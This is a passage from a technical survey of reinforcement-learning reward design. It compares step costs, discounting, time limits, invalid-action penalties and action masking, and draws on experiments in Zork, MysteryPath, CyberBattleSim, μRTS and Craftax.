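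The shortcut can also produce a cost too small to guide exploration. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical noise in the outputs of a newly initialised value network at about 0.01. In a DQN with that much noise, a single step cost of 0.0005 would hardly make a tried action look worse than an untried one.

For Zork, with its limit of 600 steps, the rule gives a step cost of about 0.0017 for a reward of 1. Yin and May's cost of 0.1 is 60 times as large. Without discounting, ten steps cancel a clipped reward of 1, and the step costs of the expert's 345-step solution total 34.5. This does not necessarily harm an agent that has no quick way to end the game, because it incurs the cost of 600 steps whatever it does. But if the agent can end the game quickly, a cost this large leaves little room for error.

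When rewards are spread over the whole episode, it is natural to compare the step cost with the smallest reward worth a step. In *MarsExplorer*, Koutras, Kapoutsis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to map unknown terrain. It earned 1 for each newly explored cell and lost 0.5 per step, which they kept below 1 so that a new cell would still be worth a move. Driving into a known obstacle or off the map ended the episode, but the penalty equalled the number of cells in the grid, 441 in their experiments. Without discounting, crashing would give a higher return only if the robot otherwise faced more than 882 further steps without exploring a new cell.

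### When a discount or a time limit serves better

A designer who only wants shorter solutions may not need a step cost. With a goal reward and $\gamma$ below 1, a shorter route already has a higher return, and the agent gains nothing by ending the episode early, because quitting returns zero. A lower $\gamma$ strengthens the preference for earlier rewards, but it doesn't guide the search for the first success, and it makes the return from a distant goal harder to distinguish from zero.

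The discount factor can also change which route is best. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an agent walked along a cliff in gusty wind. Falling gave a reward of −100 and sent the agent back to the start, while reaching the goal gave +10. The best route was short and risky with $\gamma = 0.99$, but took a long detour away from the edge with $\gamma = 0.5$, because heavier discounting reduced the value of the distant goal relative to the nearby danger. Varying $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.99 had almost no effect on the speed of learning.

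Discounting causes a different problem when the agent can get trapped, as a wheeled robot can at the bottom of a staircase. Koenig and Liu (2002) show in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* that a step cost without discounting guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal, if any plan can. With discounting, neither a step cost nor a goal reward guarantees this.

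Discounting limits the total cost of being trapped, so an agent may risk a trap to shorten its route. Suppose that each step costs 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying in the trap forever then costs 10, and a safe route of 30 steps costs about 9.6. A one-step shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or the trap costs $1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 5.5$ on average, so the agent takes the shortcut. Without discounting, the trap has an infinite cost and the agent takes the safe route. This argument applies only if the episode and its step costs continue inside the trap. If falling in ends the episode, the step cost makes the trap more attractive.

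A time limit is a better tool when the agent's main problem is wandering off. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 120-by-120 grid with the goal 40 steps from the start. Returning the agent to the start from time to time sped up learning, and by more than it sped up a random searcher that did not learn. The best policy stayed the same because the resets did not update the Q-values.

Resets at fixed intervals, which are similar to an ordinary time limit, gave the largest gain but worked over a narrower range than random resets. Intervals that were too short cut off attempts that would have succeeded. A time limit should therefore be well above $N$, and the learning target should still include the future value at the cutoff, as Pardo and colleagues advise.

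### Agents that end the episode to stop the cost

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks that expose a tendency to end episodes early or to prolong them. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue the episode as long as it can, and -1 in EarlyTerm-, so it should end the episode at once.

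They used the pair to test programs that learn from an expert's demonstrations. Several of these use generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent earns more for actions that look like the expert's. One implementation of this method succeeded in EarlyTerm- and failed in EarlyTerm+. Two other implementations matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random play in EarlyTerm-. Such programs often give the end of an episode a value of zero. The agent's choice to continue or end the episode can then depend on the sign of the learned rewards, regardless of what the expert did.

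Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show what a trained agent does when a constant cost is its only reward. In one of their experiments they left the classifier untrained, so the agent received about -0.69 on every step regardless of its action. They trained it with proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method, on five grid-world tasks:

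| Task | What ends the episode, apart from the time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0.25 |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, though only the red one counts | 0.38 |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, which counts only after the red one | 0.00 |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0.65 |

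The agent solved Empty perfectly without any information about the goal, because reaching it was the only way to stop the cost. In GoToDoor, it went to the nearest door, whatever its colour. Its success rate was about 0.25 during training and 0.38 in the final test of 60 episodes. In RedBlueDoors, it never completed the task. With a constant positive reward of the same size, the agent failed every task.

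These agents had no goal reward to weigh against the cost, so the experiment shows the extreme case. It also shows why a step cost can look harmless when tested only in a task like Empty, where agents learn fast and episodes are short. In a task with a second way to end the episode, agents may still learn fast and finish quickly while the success rate collapses.

### Large constant costs and slow value learning

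A step cost can slow training even if the agent has no way to quit. The expected return includes all the step costs still to come, so the network has to learn how long the episode will last, as Schaul and colleagues point out. If the cost is large, this part of the return can be much larger than the part that depends on playing well.

The Atari game Skiing gives large negative rewards on every step as part of its own scoring. A new value network starts with outputs near zero, far above the true returns. In tests without reward clipping, Schaul and colleagues found that up to 500 million frames could pass before the network's average value was accurate. They then set the output layer's bias, a constant added to every estimate, to match the average return at the start of training. The values became accurate much sooner, and the agent passed human level after 2 billion frames. Agent57, an earlier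 and more complex agent, had needed 78 billion. The result comes from three runs per setting in a single game, and Schaul and colleagues call it preliminary.

In a long episode, the amount that the value estimates have to fall approaches $c/(1-\gamma)$, so lowering the step cost from 0.1 to 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces the drop from 10 to 0.5. Initializing the output bias to the average return removes most of this drop, but it also removes the optimism that makes a step cost useful for exploration. This initialization therefore suits games like Skiing, where the cost is part of the game, better than tasks where the designer added the cost to make the agent explore.

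## Penalising invalid actions and negative replies

Unlike a step cost, which applies whatever the agent does, an invalid-action penalty applies only after a refusal, so the training code must be able to recognize refusals. The designer must also choose the size of the penalty, decide whether repeated refusals should carry a larger one, and check that the agent keeps trying new actions. That check is easy to skip, but in some of the experiments below a penalty reduced the agent's success to zero.

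### Detecting a refusal

The environment's own code gives the most reliable signal of whether a command is valid. Jericho, an interface to Zork and similar games described in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), can report whether a command changed the game world. To list every valid command in a position, it saves the game, tries each candidate, checks for a change and restores the save, which slows the simulation considerably (*TextWorldExpress*, 2022). A penalty avoids most of that slowdown because it needs the check only for the command the agent has just typed. But a command that only provides information, such as reading a sign, may leave the world unchanged, and the check would then count it as invalid even though the game accepted it.

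Without such a flag, the code has to check the wording of the reply. Yin and May looked for phrases such as "you can't" and "you don't". This takes one line of code and works fairly well because many games share the same stock refusals. But a list of only those two phrases would miss the Zork reply "you need a machete to go west". Adding "you need" would catch it, but the agent would then lose reward for finding out what to look for. A listed phrase can also appear after a successful command, as in the made-up reply "You open the chest, but you can't see the bottom."

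A trained classifier handles varied wording better than a search for fixed phrases. *NAIL* (Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that won a 2018 competition for playing unfamiliar text games. The agent judged replies with a small text classifier trained on 1,337 replies to successful commands and 705 replies to failed ones. The table compares some of the classifier's estimates with the results of a search for Yin and May's two phrases.

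| Reply | Contains "you can't" or "you don't" | Classifier's probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| You can't go that way. | Yes | 0 |
| You try to push past, but vines block your way. | No | 0.0009 |
| I don't know the word xyzzy. | No | 0.1145 |
| Even with a lamp, you would not chance these stairs in the darkness. | No | 0.6366 |
| The grating opens. | No | 0.9998 |

The phrase search misses three refusals here and the classifier misses one. NAIL also put some refusals to better use than counting them as failures, by following the suggestions in them. When a game replied "You'll have to get out of bed first", one of NAIL's modules extracted "get out of bed" and typed it as a command.

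A sentiment classifier goes further and scores how good or bad the text sounds. Deshpande and Fleisig (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, added 0.1 times such a score, which ran from -1 to 1, to the reward of a DQN playing cooking games. They ignored scores between -0.7 and 0.7, where the classifier was unsure. Most of their classifiers were versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, and they tuned one of these on 524 won and 524 lost games. They trained each agent for 20 epochs on ten games and counted only the environment's own rewards:

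| Source of the extra reward | Total score over 20 epochs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| BERT tuned on won and lost games | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| BERT tuned on film reviews | 32.1 | 4.1 |
| BERT tuned on chat between players | 23.7 | 3.0 |
| Naive Bayes (word counts) trained on won and lost games | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A good classifier seems to have helped the agent and a crude one to have badly hurt its performance, though the table doesn't show how much scores varied between runs. The games also gave rewards for intermediate steps. When Deshpande and Fleisig removed those and left only the reward for finishing, no agent's total score exceeded 0.7, with or without sentiment rewards.

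Sentiment is a poor way to detect refusals because it scores the whole description. An agent may lose reward for entering a gloomy cellar on the right route and gain some for a pointless command in a pleasant garden. It could even collect the bonus by staying in the garden, which is why Deshpande and Fleisig kept the multiplier small. Potential-based shaping that uses the text's score as the potential would remove that incentive. For detecting refusals alone, an environment flag is the better choice where one exists. The next best is a phrase list that leaves out replies containing hints.

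### Choosing the size

The size of the penalty affects the best policy only when some refusals are useful, and it then has to be smaller than the benefit of those refusals. In the earlier examples of the stuck door, the two boxes and the guard, any penalty below 0.4 would have left the better plan with the higher return. After clipping, Yin and May's agent gets -1 for a refused command and -0.1 for an ordinary move, a penalty of 0.9, which would be too large in all three examples.

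Even a small penalty can be harmful. The penalties in this section range from the full size of the reward for success, in Yin and May's recipe, to 1/128 of it, in an experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues. The smallest penalty prevented the agent from learning at all. Huang and Ontañón tried a range of penalty sizes in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) and got good results on small game maps but not on larger ones. Which actions are penalised, and whether the agent has found any reward by the time it is penalised, matter at least as much as the penalty's size.

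### Charging more for repeats

Yin and May noticed that their agents got stuck repeating failed commands. An agent would type "go west", read that it needed a machete, and keep typing "go west". Yin and May called repetitions that earned no positive reward "repeated bad tries". To discourage these, they subtracted an extra 0.1 when an agent repeated a step that had a negative reward, and a larger amount if it immediately did so again.

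| Agent | Training steps | Repeated bad tries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the repeat penalty | 2,075,356 | 181,209 | 8.73% |
| With the repeat penalty | 1,596,224 | 56,058 | 3.51% |

The agent with the repeat penalty converged in about half a million steps. When Yin and May also reordered the words of each sentence by grammar, it converged in about a quarter of a million. With reordering alone, it took about 1.2 million.

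These differences are large, but the penalty may not be the only cause. The penalized run was also shorter. Yin and May lowered the share of random actions steadily from 100% to almost zero over two million steps, so if both agents followed that schedule, the penalized one was still acting at random about 20% of the time when its run ended. The other run included the last stretch, when the agent almost always took the action it rated highest and was most likely to loop. Part of the drop in repeats could come from stopping earlier. Yin and May also report no additional runs with different random seeds.

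Even if the faster convergence is real, its cause is uncertain. The agent may have wasted fewer steps, or it may have trained more often on its mistakes, because the replay memory prioritised transitions with large temporal-difference errors and a new penalty creates such errors. Yin and May did not test whether a fixed penalty for repeats would have worked as well as a growing one.

If the code clips the reward after adding the repeat penalty, the penalty has no effect on the refusals that the phrase list catches, because a reply with "you can't" is already at -1 on the first attempt. The machete reply starts at -0.1 because of the step cost, so an extra 0.1 each time lowers it to -1 on the ninth repetition.

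Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, use a simpler rule that subtracts 1/40 of the reward for success whenever the environment's reply exactly matches one from earlier in the episode. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, where every failed command gets the reply "Nothing happens." The first failure in an episode therefore goes unpenalised, and each later one gets the same penalty, whichever command failed. In a game with more varied replies, this rule would suit hints well, because the agent could read about the machete once without penalty and would be penalised only for asking again.

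A small language model was trained once with the penalty and once without it, using the same random seed and the same training games. After 100 training steps, the success rate in familiar rooms was 57.8% with the penalty and 39.1% without it. In new rooms, it was 52.3% with the penalty and 34.4% without it. The penalty also reduced the number of failed commands per episode in familiar rooms, not counting the first, from 9.87 to 4.65. This comparison is cleaner than the one in Zork because only the penalty differs, but it too relies on one run per condition.

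The rule also penalises returning to a place that looks the same as before, and the penalised agent revisited far fewer places. The gain may therefore come as much from better searching as from fewer failed commands. In Zork, the player has to carry treasures home through familiar rooms, so a designer would do better to penalise only refused commands.

### How a penalty can stop exploration

Before an agent's first success, almost every new action loses reward or does nothing. Suppose an agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or type one of 100 untested commands. One command gives a reward of 1, and the other 99 are invalid and incur a penalty of 0.1 each. The best policy is to type the rewarded command, but a random try is worth 0.01 - 0.099 = -0.089 on average, so waiting looks better until the agent finds that command. After 20 random tries, there is about an 82% chance that the agent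 has received only penalties.

An invalid-action penalty discourages exploration because it falls mostly on untried actions, while the familiar safe ones stay at zero. A step cost has the opposite effect because it also makes familiar actions look worse.

In a neural network policy, states share parameters, so when training makes an action less likely in states where it is invalid, the action can also become less likely in unvisited states where it is valid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* and prove that the decline can be exponential. In Zork, for example, "take the egg" is useless almost everywhere. An agent that has learned this in the house and the forest may be less likely to try it when it reaches the tree that holds the egg.

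### The MysteryPath experiment

Malegaonkar and colleagues show how complete the effect can be in their game MysteryPath, where an agent crosses a grid along an invisible path. The agent can see its own position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start, so it has to remember which squares were safe. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

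In one version, each step off the path also carried a penalty of 1/128, so an agent that fell on every step would lose only 1 in total. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six network architectures with PPO, five with a memory and one without, using ten random seeds for each. The five with a memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes and the one without in 6%, but all six had a success rate of 0% when trained with the penalty.

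They describe the best policy as unchanged because falls are avoidable. Strictly, that holds only for an agent that already knows the path, since one that has to find it will fall a few times. But the penalties for those falls are far too small to make staying on safe squares the better policy. One architecture, GatedDeltaNet, later reached 63% success under the same penalty with about seven falls per episode. Ignoring discounting, its average return was about 0.63 - 7/128 ≈ 0.58, whereas an agent that stays on safe squares gets 0.

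In the training records, the penalized agents stopped falling, and their episodes ran to the full 128 steps. They still moved at random, but only among squares they had learned were safe. In 20 million steps, none of them reached the goal, so the reward of 1 never appeared in their data. Their value estimates were accurate for the data they had collected, and more training on it could not have helped.

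Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a novelty bonus, a small extra reward for observations unlike earlier ones. They tried two kinds, E3B and NovelD, with the penalty still in place:

| Architecture | Penalty only | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
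| Mamba-2 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Either bonus restored learning in all five agents with a memory, and they did nearly as well as with the same bonus and no penalty. The first success came within 10,000 steps in the runs for which Malegaonkar and colleagues list its time.

They argue that the bonus does not work by outweighing the penalty, since E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times. But these averages don't rule out that explanation, because NovelD gives a bonus only on some first visits. If fewer than three steps in ten earned a bonus, the average bonus on those steps was larger than the penalty.

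### Why MemoryS13 did not freeze

In MemoryS13, the agent starts near a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and chooses the matching object at a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues penalised every move by 1/845, again the reward for success divided by the maximum number of steps. The penalty did not make any architecture's performance collapse. Three architectures chose correctly about half the time with or without the penalty. The two best fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and from 0.86 to 0.79, but both drops were small compared with the variation between seeds.

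Malegaonkar and colleagues suggest that this game has no state where an agent can avoid penalties. However, they mention in their appendix an action called "done" that has no penalty, so an agent could avoid every penalty by standing still.

The odds of success are a better explanation. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses is right half the time, so it receives the reward of 1 early and often. Even a 50-move route reduces the return by only about 0.06, while guessing gains 0.5 on average. The step cost also applies equally to every move, whereas the MysteryPath penalty targets steps that test unknown squares. No experiment separates the effects of these two differences, but both make it easier for an agent to keep exploring.

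### A penalty, no penalty or zero reward

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of treating invalid actions in CyberBattleSim, which simulates attacks on a computer network. The attacker can exploit a weakness on a machine it controls, exploit one on another machine, or use stolen credentials to connect to a new machine and take it over. Each action needs details such as a target, a port or a set of credentials, and most combinations are invalid.

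The original simulator crashed on an invalid action, so Kunz and colleagues wrote a layer of code that replaced it with a random valid one. The agent was not told about the replacement. They trained it with A2C, a policy-gradient method, on an undefended network of ten machines and varied only the reward that it received for the invalid choice:

| Reward after an invalid choice | Return in evaluation |
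|---|---|
| -1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| 0, whatever the replacement earned | 359 |

With the penalty, the agent settled on actions that were always valid but earned no reward. It never chose to connect to another machine, because most earlier attempts had brought a penalty, and without connecting it could not spread through the network.

When the reward was left unchanged, an invalid choice was sometimes credited with a reward earned by the action that replaced it, so the agent had trouble telling valid actions from invalid ones. Setting the reward for invalid choices to zero removed this false credit without penalising the attempt. An invalid choice still delays later rewards and uses up one of the episode's 2,000 steps.

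The gap between 283 and 359 is less certain than the failure under the -1 penalty. Kunz and colleagues give no error margins for these three results, and elsewhere in the paper an A2C agent trained with the zero-reward rule scored 320.6 ± 34.1, so much of the gap could be noise. The comparison may also favour agents that choose invalid actions. If the code still replaced those choices with random valid actions during evaluation, such agents collected points from the replacements, while the cautious agent did not.

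Yin and May's agent received the same -1 for refused commands and still learned to score, likely in part because of how it explored. A DQN's random actions do not depend on its Q-values. PPO and A2C explore by sampling from the policy, so a penalty that lowers an action's probability also makes them less likely to discover that the action is useful. Yin and May had also limited the agent's choices to commands from a winning game.

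### Size and schedule

A penalty can work well when the agent also has a reachable reward. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as not repeating a request that the system has just refused. Agents rewarded only for success broke the rules in nearly every episode. A penalty for each violation brought violations close to zero while success stayed high, though the training also rewarded the correct alternative and started from a few demonstrations. With a penalty but no reward for success, every run ended with a success rate of zero.

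Together, these experiments support the following procedure:

1. Start by giving refused actions zero reward, and record how often they occur. Add a penalty only if they still use up many steps once the agent has begun to score.
2. Hold the penalty back until the agent reaches some positive reward regularly, or combine it with a novelty bonus. None of these experiments tested a delayed penalty. The case for one is that the frozen agents in MysteryPath had never seen the reward for success.
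3. Make the first refusal of each kind free in every episode and charge for exact repeats. This protects hints and still discourages loops.
4. Choose a size at which the refusals in a reasonably good episode cost only a small part of the reward for success. Dupty and colleagues' 1/40 is a sensible first try, at which four repeats cost 10% of that reward. The MysteryPath penalty also passed this test, so a small size is no substitute for the second step.
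5. If the penalty grows with each repeat, set a maximum and make sure that clipping does not cancel the growth.
6. Fade the penalty out once refusals are rare, as Li and Shi do, and check that they do not return.

Refusals can fall because the penalty is working or because the agents have given up, as they did in MysteryPath. The policy's randomness stayed high there, so it is not a reliable warning sign either. More useful measures are how many different valid actions the agent uses, how often it tries the kind of action that fails most, and how long ago it last earned a positive reward. In CyberBattleSim, counting attempted connections would have revealed the problem. If the first two measures fall and the time since the last reward grows as refusals drop, the penalty is suppressing exploration and should be smaller or start later.

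## Masking invalid actions instead of penalising them

An agent learns from an invalid-action penalty only by trying the action and having it refused. If the training code can tell in advance which actions are valid, it can remove the others before the agent chooses, which is called action masking. The agent then makes no invalid choices, so the designer doesn't need to set a penalty.

### Four actions, one of them invalid

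A policy network usually produces one score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Masking changes this procedure in one place:

1. Look up which actions are valid in the current state.
2. Replace the logit of every invalid action with a very large negative number, such as $-10^8$.
3. Apply the softmax, which now gives the invalid actions a probability of almost exactly zero, and sample an action.
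4. Store the mask with the action, and use the same masked probabilities when updating the network.

Huang and Ontañón, in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate this with four actions whose logits are all 1. The episode ends after one action, with a reward of 1. Suppose that the agent picks $a_0$ and that $a_2$ is invalid:

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ (invalid) | $a_3$ |
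|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | -0.33 | 0 | -0.33 |

The gradient is the return times the derivative of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the logits. This derivative is 1 − p for the chosen action's logit and −p for every other logit, where p is the probability of the action that the logit belongs to. An action with zero probability is never chosen, so the gradient for its logit is zero.

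With a penalty of 1 and no mask, an agent that picked $a_2$ would receive -1, and the same formula would give a gradient of -0.75 for its logit. The update would make $a_2$ less likely in this state and, through the shared weights, possibly in states where it is needed. The masked update does not discourage $a_2$ in this way, but it also does not teach the network when $a_2$ is invalid.

The masked update is still a true policy gradient, taken for the masked policy. The policy gradient theorem requires that the agent sample from a policy whose probabilities are differentiable in the network's weights, and that the update use those same probabilities. Masking keeps the probabilities differentiable because, in any given state, it either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant.

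Masking in a DQN means setting the Q-values of invalid actions to minus infinity. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies this to assembly lines, does so both when the agent chooses an action and when computing the loss. The second step is easy to forget, but if the maximum in the learning target still includes invalid actions, it can pick up an overestimated value for one of them. That error then spreads to the values of earlier states, and experience can't correct it because the agent never tries the action.

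### A mask is an infinite penalty

*VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess, explicitly links penalties to masking. A move outside the permitted set brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives such moves zero probability, which a mask does directly.

A mask therefore preserves the best policy only if that policy never needs the excluded actions. In the earlier examples of the stuck door, the two boxes and the guard, the better plan remained optimal when the penalty was below 0.4, but a mask would rule it out however much reward it earned.

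The risk is greater when a mask encodes advice as well as rules. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses both kinds of mask in a paint shop with several storage lanes. One mask excludes impossible actions, such as storing in a full lane or retrieving from an empty one. Others enforce human rules of thumb, such as a greedy rule for retrieval, and these can exclude the best action.

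### The μRTS experiment

Huang and Ontañón compared masks and penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker harvested a resource and 1 each time a worker brought a resource back to base. They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps in games of at most 200 steps, using four random seeds per setting.

An action in this game has eight parts, including which unit should act, what it should do and which unit it should attack. The agent names a unit by its square on the map, and usually only two units can act. A random choice of square is therefore valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the acting unit and the attack target, so masked agents could still make other invalid choices, such as an impossible direction.

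The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes:

| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 16×16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 |

On the smallest map, a small penalty helped, but a penalty the size of one reward stopped the agent from earning anything. On the larger maps, agents earned no more than 1 in any setting without a mask. This was true even with no penalty, so penalties can't be the main cause of the failure there. The agents had too few valid choices to learn from, and penalties did not fix this.

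The penalties did reduce invalid choices. On the 24×24 map, the agent with no penalty chose an invalid unit on about 198 of its 200 steps, while agents with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 almost never did. The penalised agents learned which units could act, but they did not learn to harvest. The result was similar for CyberBattleSim's penalised agent.

Masked agents received their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the 10×10 map, the penalised agents needed between about 8,000 and 17,000 steps. On the 16×16 map, the penalised agents received their first reward after about 2,200 steps but still learned almost nothing, so a late first reward does not fully explain their poor performance.

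Masking also scaled well. The agent needed 9% of training to reach a return of 40 on the smallest map and 18% on the largest, which had 36 times as many squares to choose from.

### Smaller gains in other tasks

Masking helps much less in Craftax, a survival game in which Zabounidis and colleagues trained PPO agents for a billion steps. Invalid actions in the game do nothing and carry no penalty. The highest-scoring type of network reached a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, it scored 19.2 without a mask and 18.9 with one.

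Two differences from μRTS probably explain this. Between 5 and 8 of the 43 actions in Craftax are valid at any time, a far larger share than on the big μRTS maps, and the agents trained 2,000 times as long. The mask made more difference during training. Without it, the probability of the action "descend" at a staircase, where it is valid, fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for over 100 million frames before recovering. With the mask, the probability stayed at roughly 50% or more.

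Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, tested masking on a factory problem with 15 jobs, 15 machines and random breakdowns, where the agent chooses which job to advance at each step. They compared a masked PPO agent with one that could choose any job. When the unmasked agent made an invalid choice, the simulator replaced it with a random valid one. Over 5 million steps, the masked agent's reward rose steadily, while the unmasked agent's fluctuated and finished lower.

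This comparison has no penalised agent. Lassoued and colleagues explain that they measured performance by the reward, so a penalty would have made the unmasked agent look worse than it was. They could have avoided this by comparing the agents by how long their schedules took to finish, which they already measured. Their stronger reason is that a penalty shifts the agent's training from scheduling to learning which actions are valid. The experiment therefore supports masking over random replacement, which also gave false credit in CyberBattleSim, but it doesn't show that masking is better than a penalty.

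### Removing the mask after training

A masked network has had no reason to learn which actions are invalid, so it may fail when the mask is unavailable. Huang and Ontañón tested this by training with the mask and evaluating without it:

| Map | Return with the mask | Return without it | Choices of an invalid unit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 129 |
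| 16×16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 150 |

The agents wasted most of their steps on the larger maps but still did far better than agents trained with penalties. In this task, an invalid action only wastes time.

Removing the mask hurt performance more in Craftax, where the return of masked agents fell from 45.6 to -0.9. Each point of lost health reduces the return by 0.1, so a return of -0.9 suggests an agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing.

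Zabounidis and colleagues solved this by training a classifier alongside the policy to predict which actions are valid. The classifier shares most of the policy's network and learns from the true masks during training. After training, its predictions replace the masks. The return was then 43.2 when they weighted each classification error by how much it would change the policy, and 21.2 when they used a standard loss without this weighting.

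An agent trained with no mask scored 43.9, so predicting valid actions did not improve the final score without true masks. It did avoid the long suppression of "descend", and it produced a list of predicted valid actions that people can inspect and correct.

Lassoued and colleagues propose a simpler way to teach the policy which actions are valid. They add the total probability of all invalid actions, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. Like a penalty, this makes invalid actions less likely, but the agent does not have to try them first. The method needs the full mask during training, and because it lowers the same logits as a penalty, it could also suppress an action in states where that action is valid. They do not report a separate test of this method.

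### Sampling with the mask but updating without it

A common mistake is to sample from the masked probabilities but use the unmasked ones in the update. In the four-action example, the agent would choose among three actions, but the update would use the gradient in the second row of the table, which is for a policy the agent did not follow.

Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. It did better than correct masking on returns, with 59.61, 40.00, 40.00 and 38.50 from the smallest map to the largest. The agents reached 59.61 by learning to cross the map and harvest resources on the other side. But the policy changed far more between updates than with correct masking, and on the 24×24 map the agents took 49% of training to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking.

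*Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns routing in optical networks, identifies a source of instability in a more careful version of this method. Let $\mu(s)$ be the total probability that the unmasked policy $\pi$ gives to valid actions. The masked policy divides each valid action's probability by this total:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(s)}$$

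Training that samples from $\pi'$ but updates $\pi$ can correct for the mismatch with the ratio $\pi/\pi'$, which equals $\mu(s)$ (0.75 in the four-action example). If nothing in training favours valid actions, $\mu(s)$ can drift towards zero and training becomes unstable. The proposed remedy adds a loss term that encourages a high $\mu(s)$ throughout training, and weakens the updates from states where $\mu(s)$ is low. A natural threshold for weakening them is the share of actions that are valid, which is the value of $\mu(s)$ under a uniformly random policy. This approach is worthwhile only if the agent must later act without a mask. Otherwise, using the masked probabilities throughout is simpler.

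### Learning which commands Zork refuses

In a text game, the agent often learns only from the game's reply that a command is invalid. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) used those replies to build a mask during play, a method they call action elimination. They combined Zork's flag for commands it can't parse with refusals such as "you cannot take that" into one signal, which was 1 if the game rejected the command and 0 otherwise. One network learned Q-values and a second learned to predict the signal for each command.

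A prediction based on one or two tries could be wrong, and an eliminated command gets no chance to prove itself. The agent therefore eliminates a command $a$ only if

$$\hat{e}(s,a) - w(s,a) > 0.6$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the predicted signal and $w$ is the uncertainty in the prediction. To calculate $w$, they fit a linear model to the features in the second network's last layer. The uncertainty shrinks as the agent tries the command in similar states.

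For a simplified illustration, suppose the agent keeps returning to a single state with one feature equal to 1, and the game refuses the command every time. With their uncertainty setting and a standard amount of regularisation (1), $n$ refusals give

$$\hat{e} - w = \frac{n}{n+1} - \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n+1}}$$

This is 0.26 after two refusals and 0.63 after seven, so the agent drops the command after the seventh. In the real system, refusals in similar states count too.

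The agent does not choose eliminated commands, either when exploring at random or when picking the command it rates best, and the maximum in the Q-learning target excludes them. Zahavy and colleagues prove that if the average signal is a linear function of the features, with high probability the agent never eliminates a valid command and Q-learning still converges. The number of times the agent tries each invalid command grows at most logarithmically. With features from a neural network, the linearity assumption holds only approximately.

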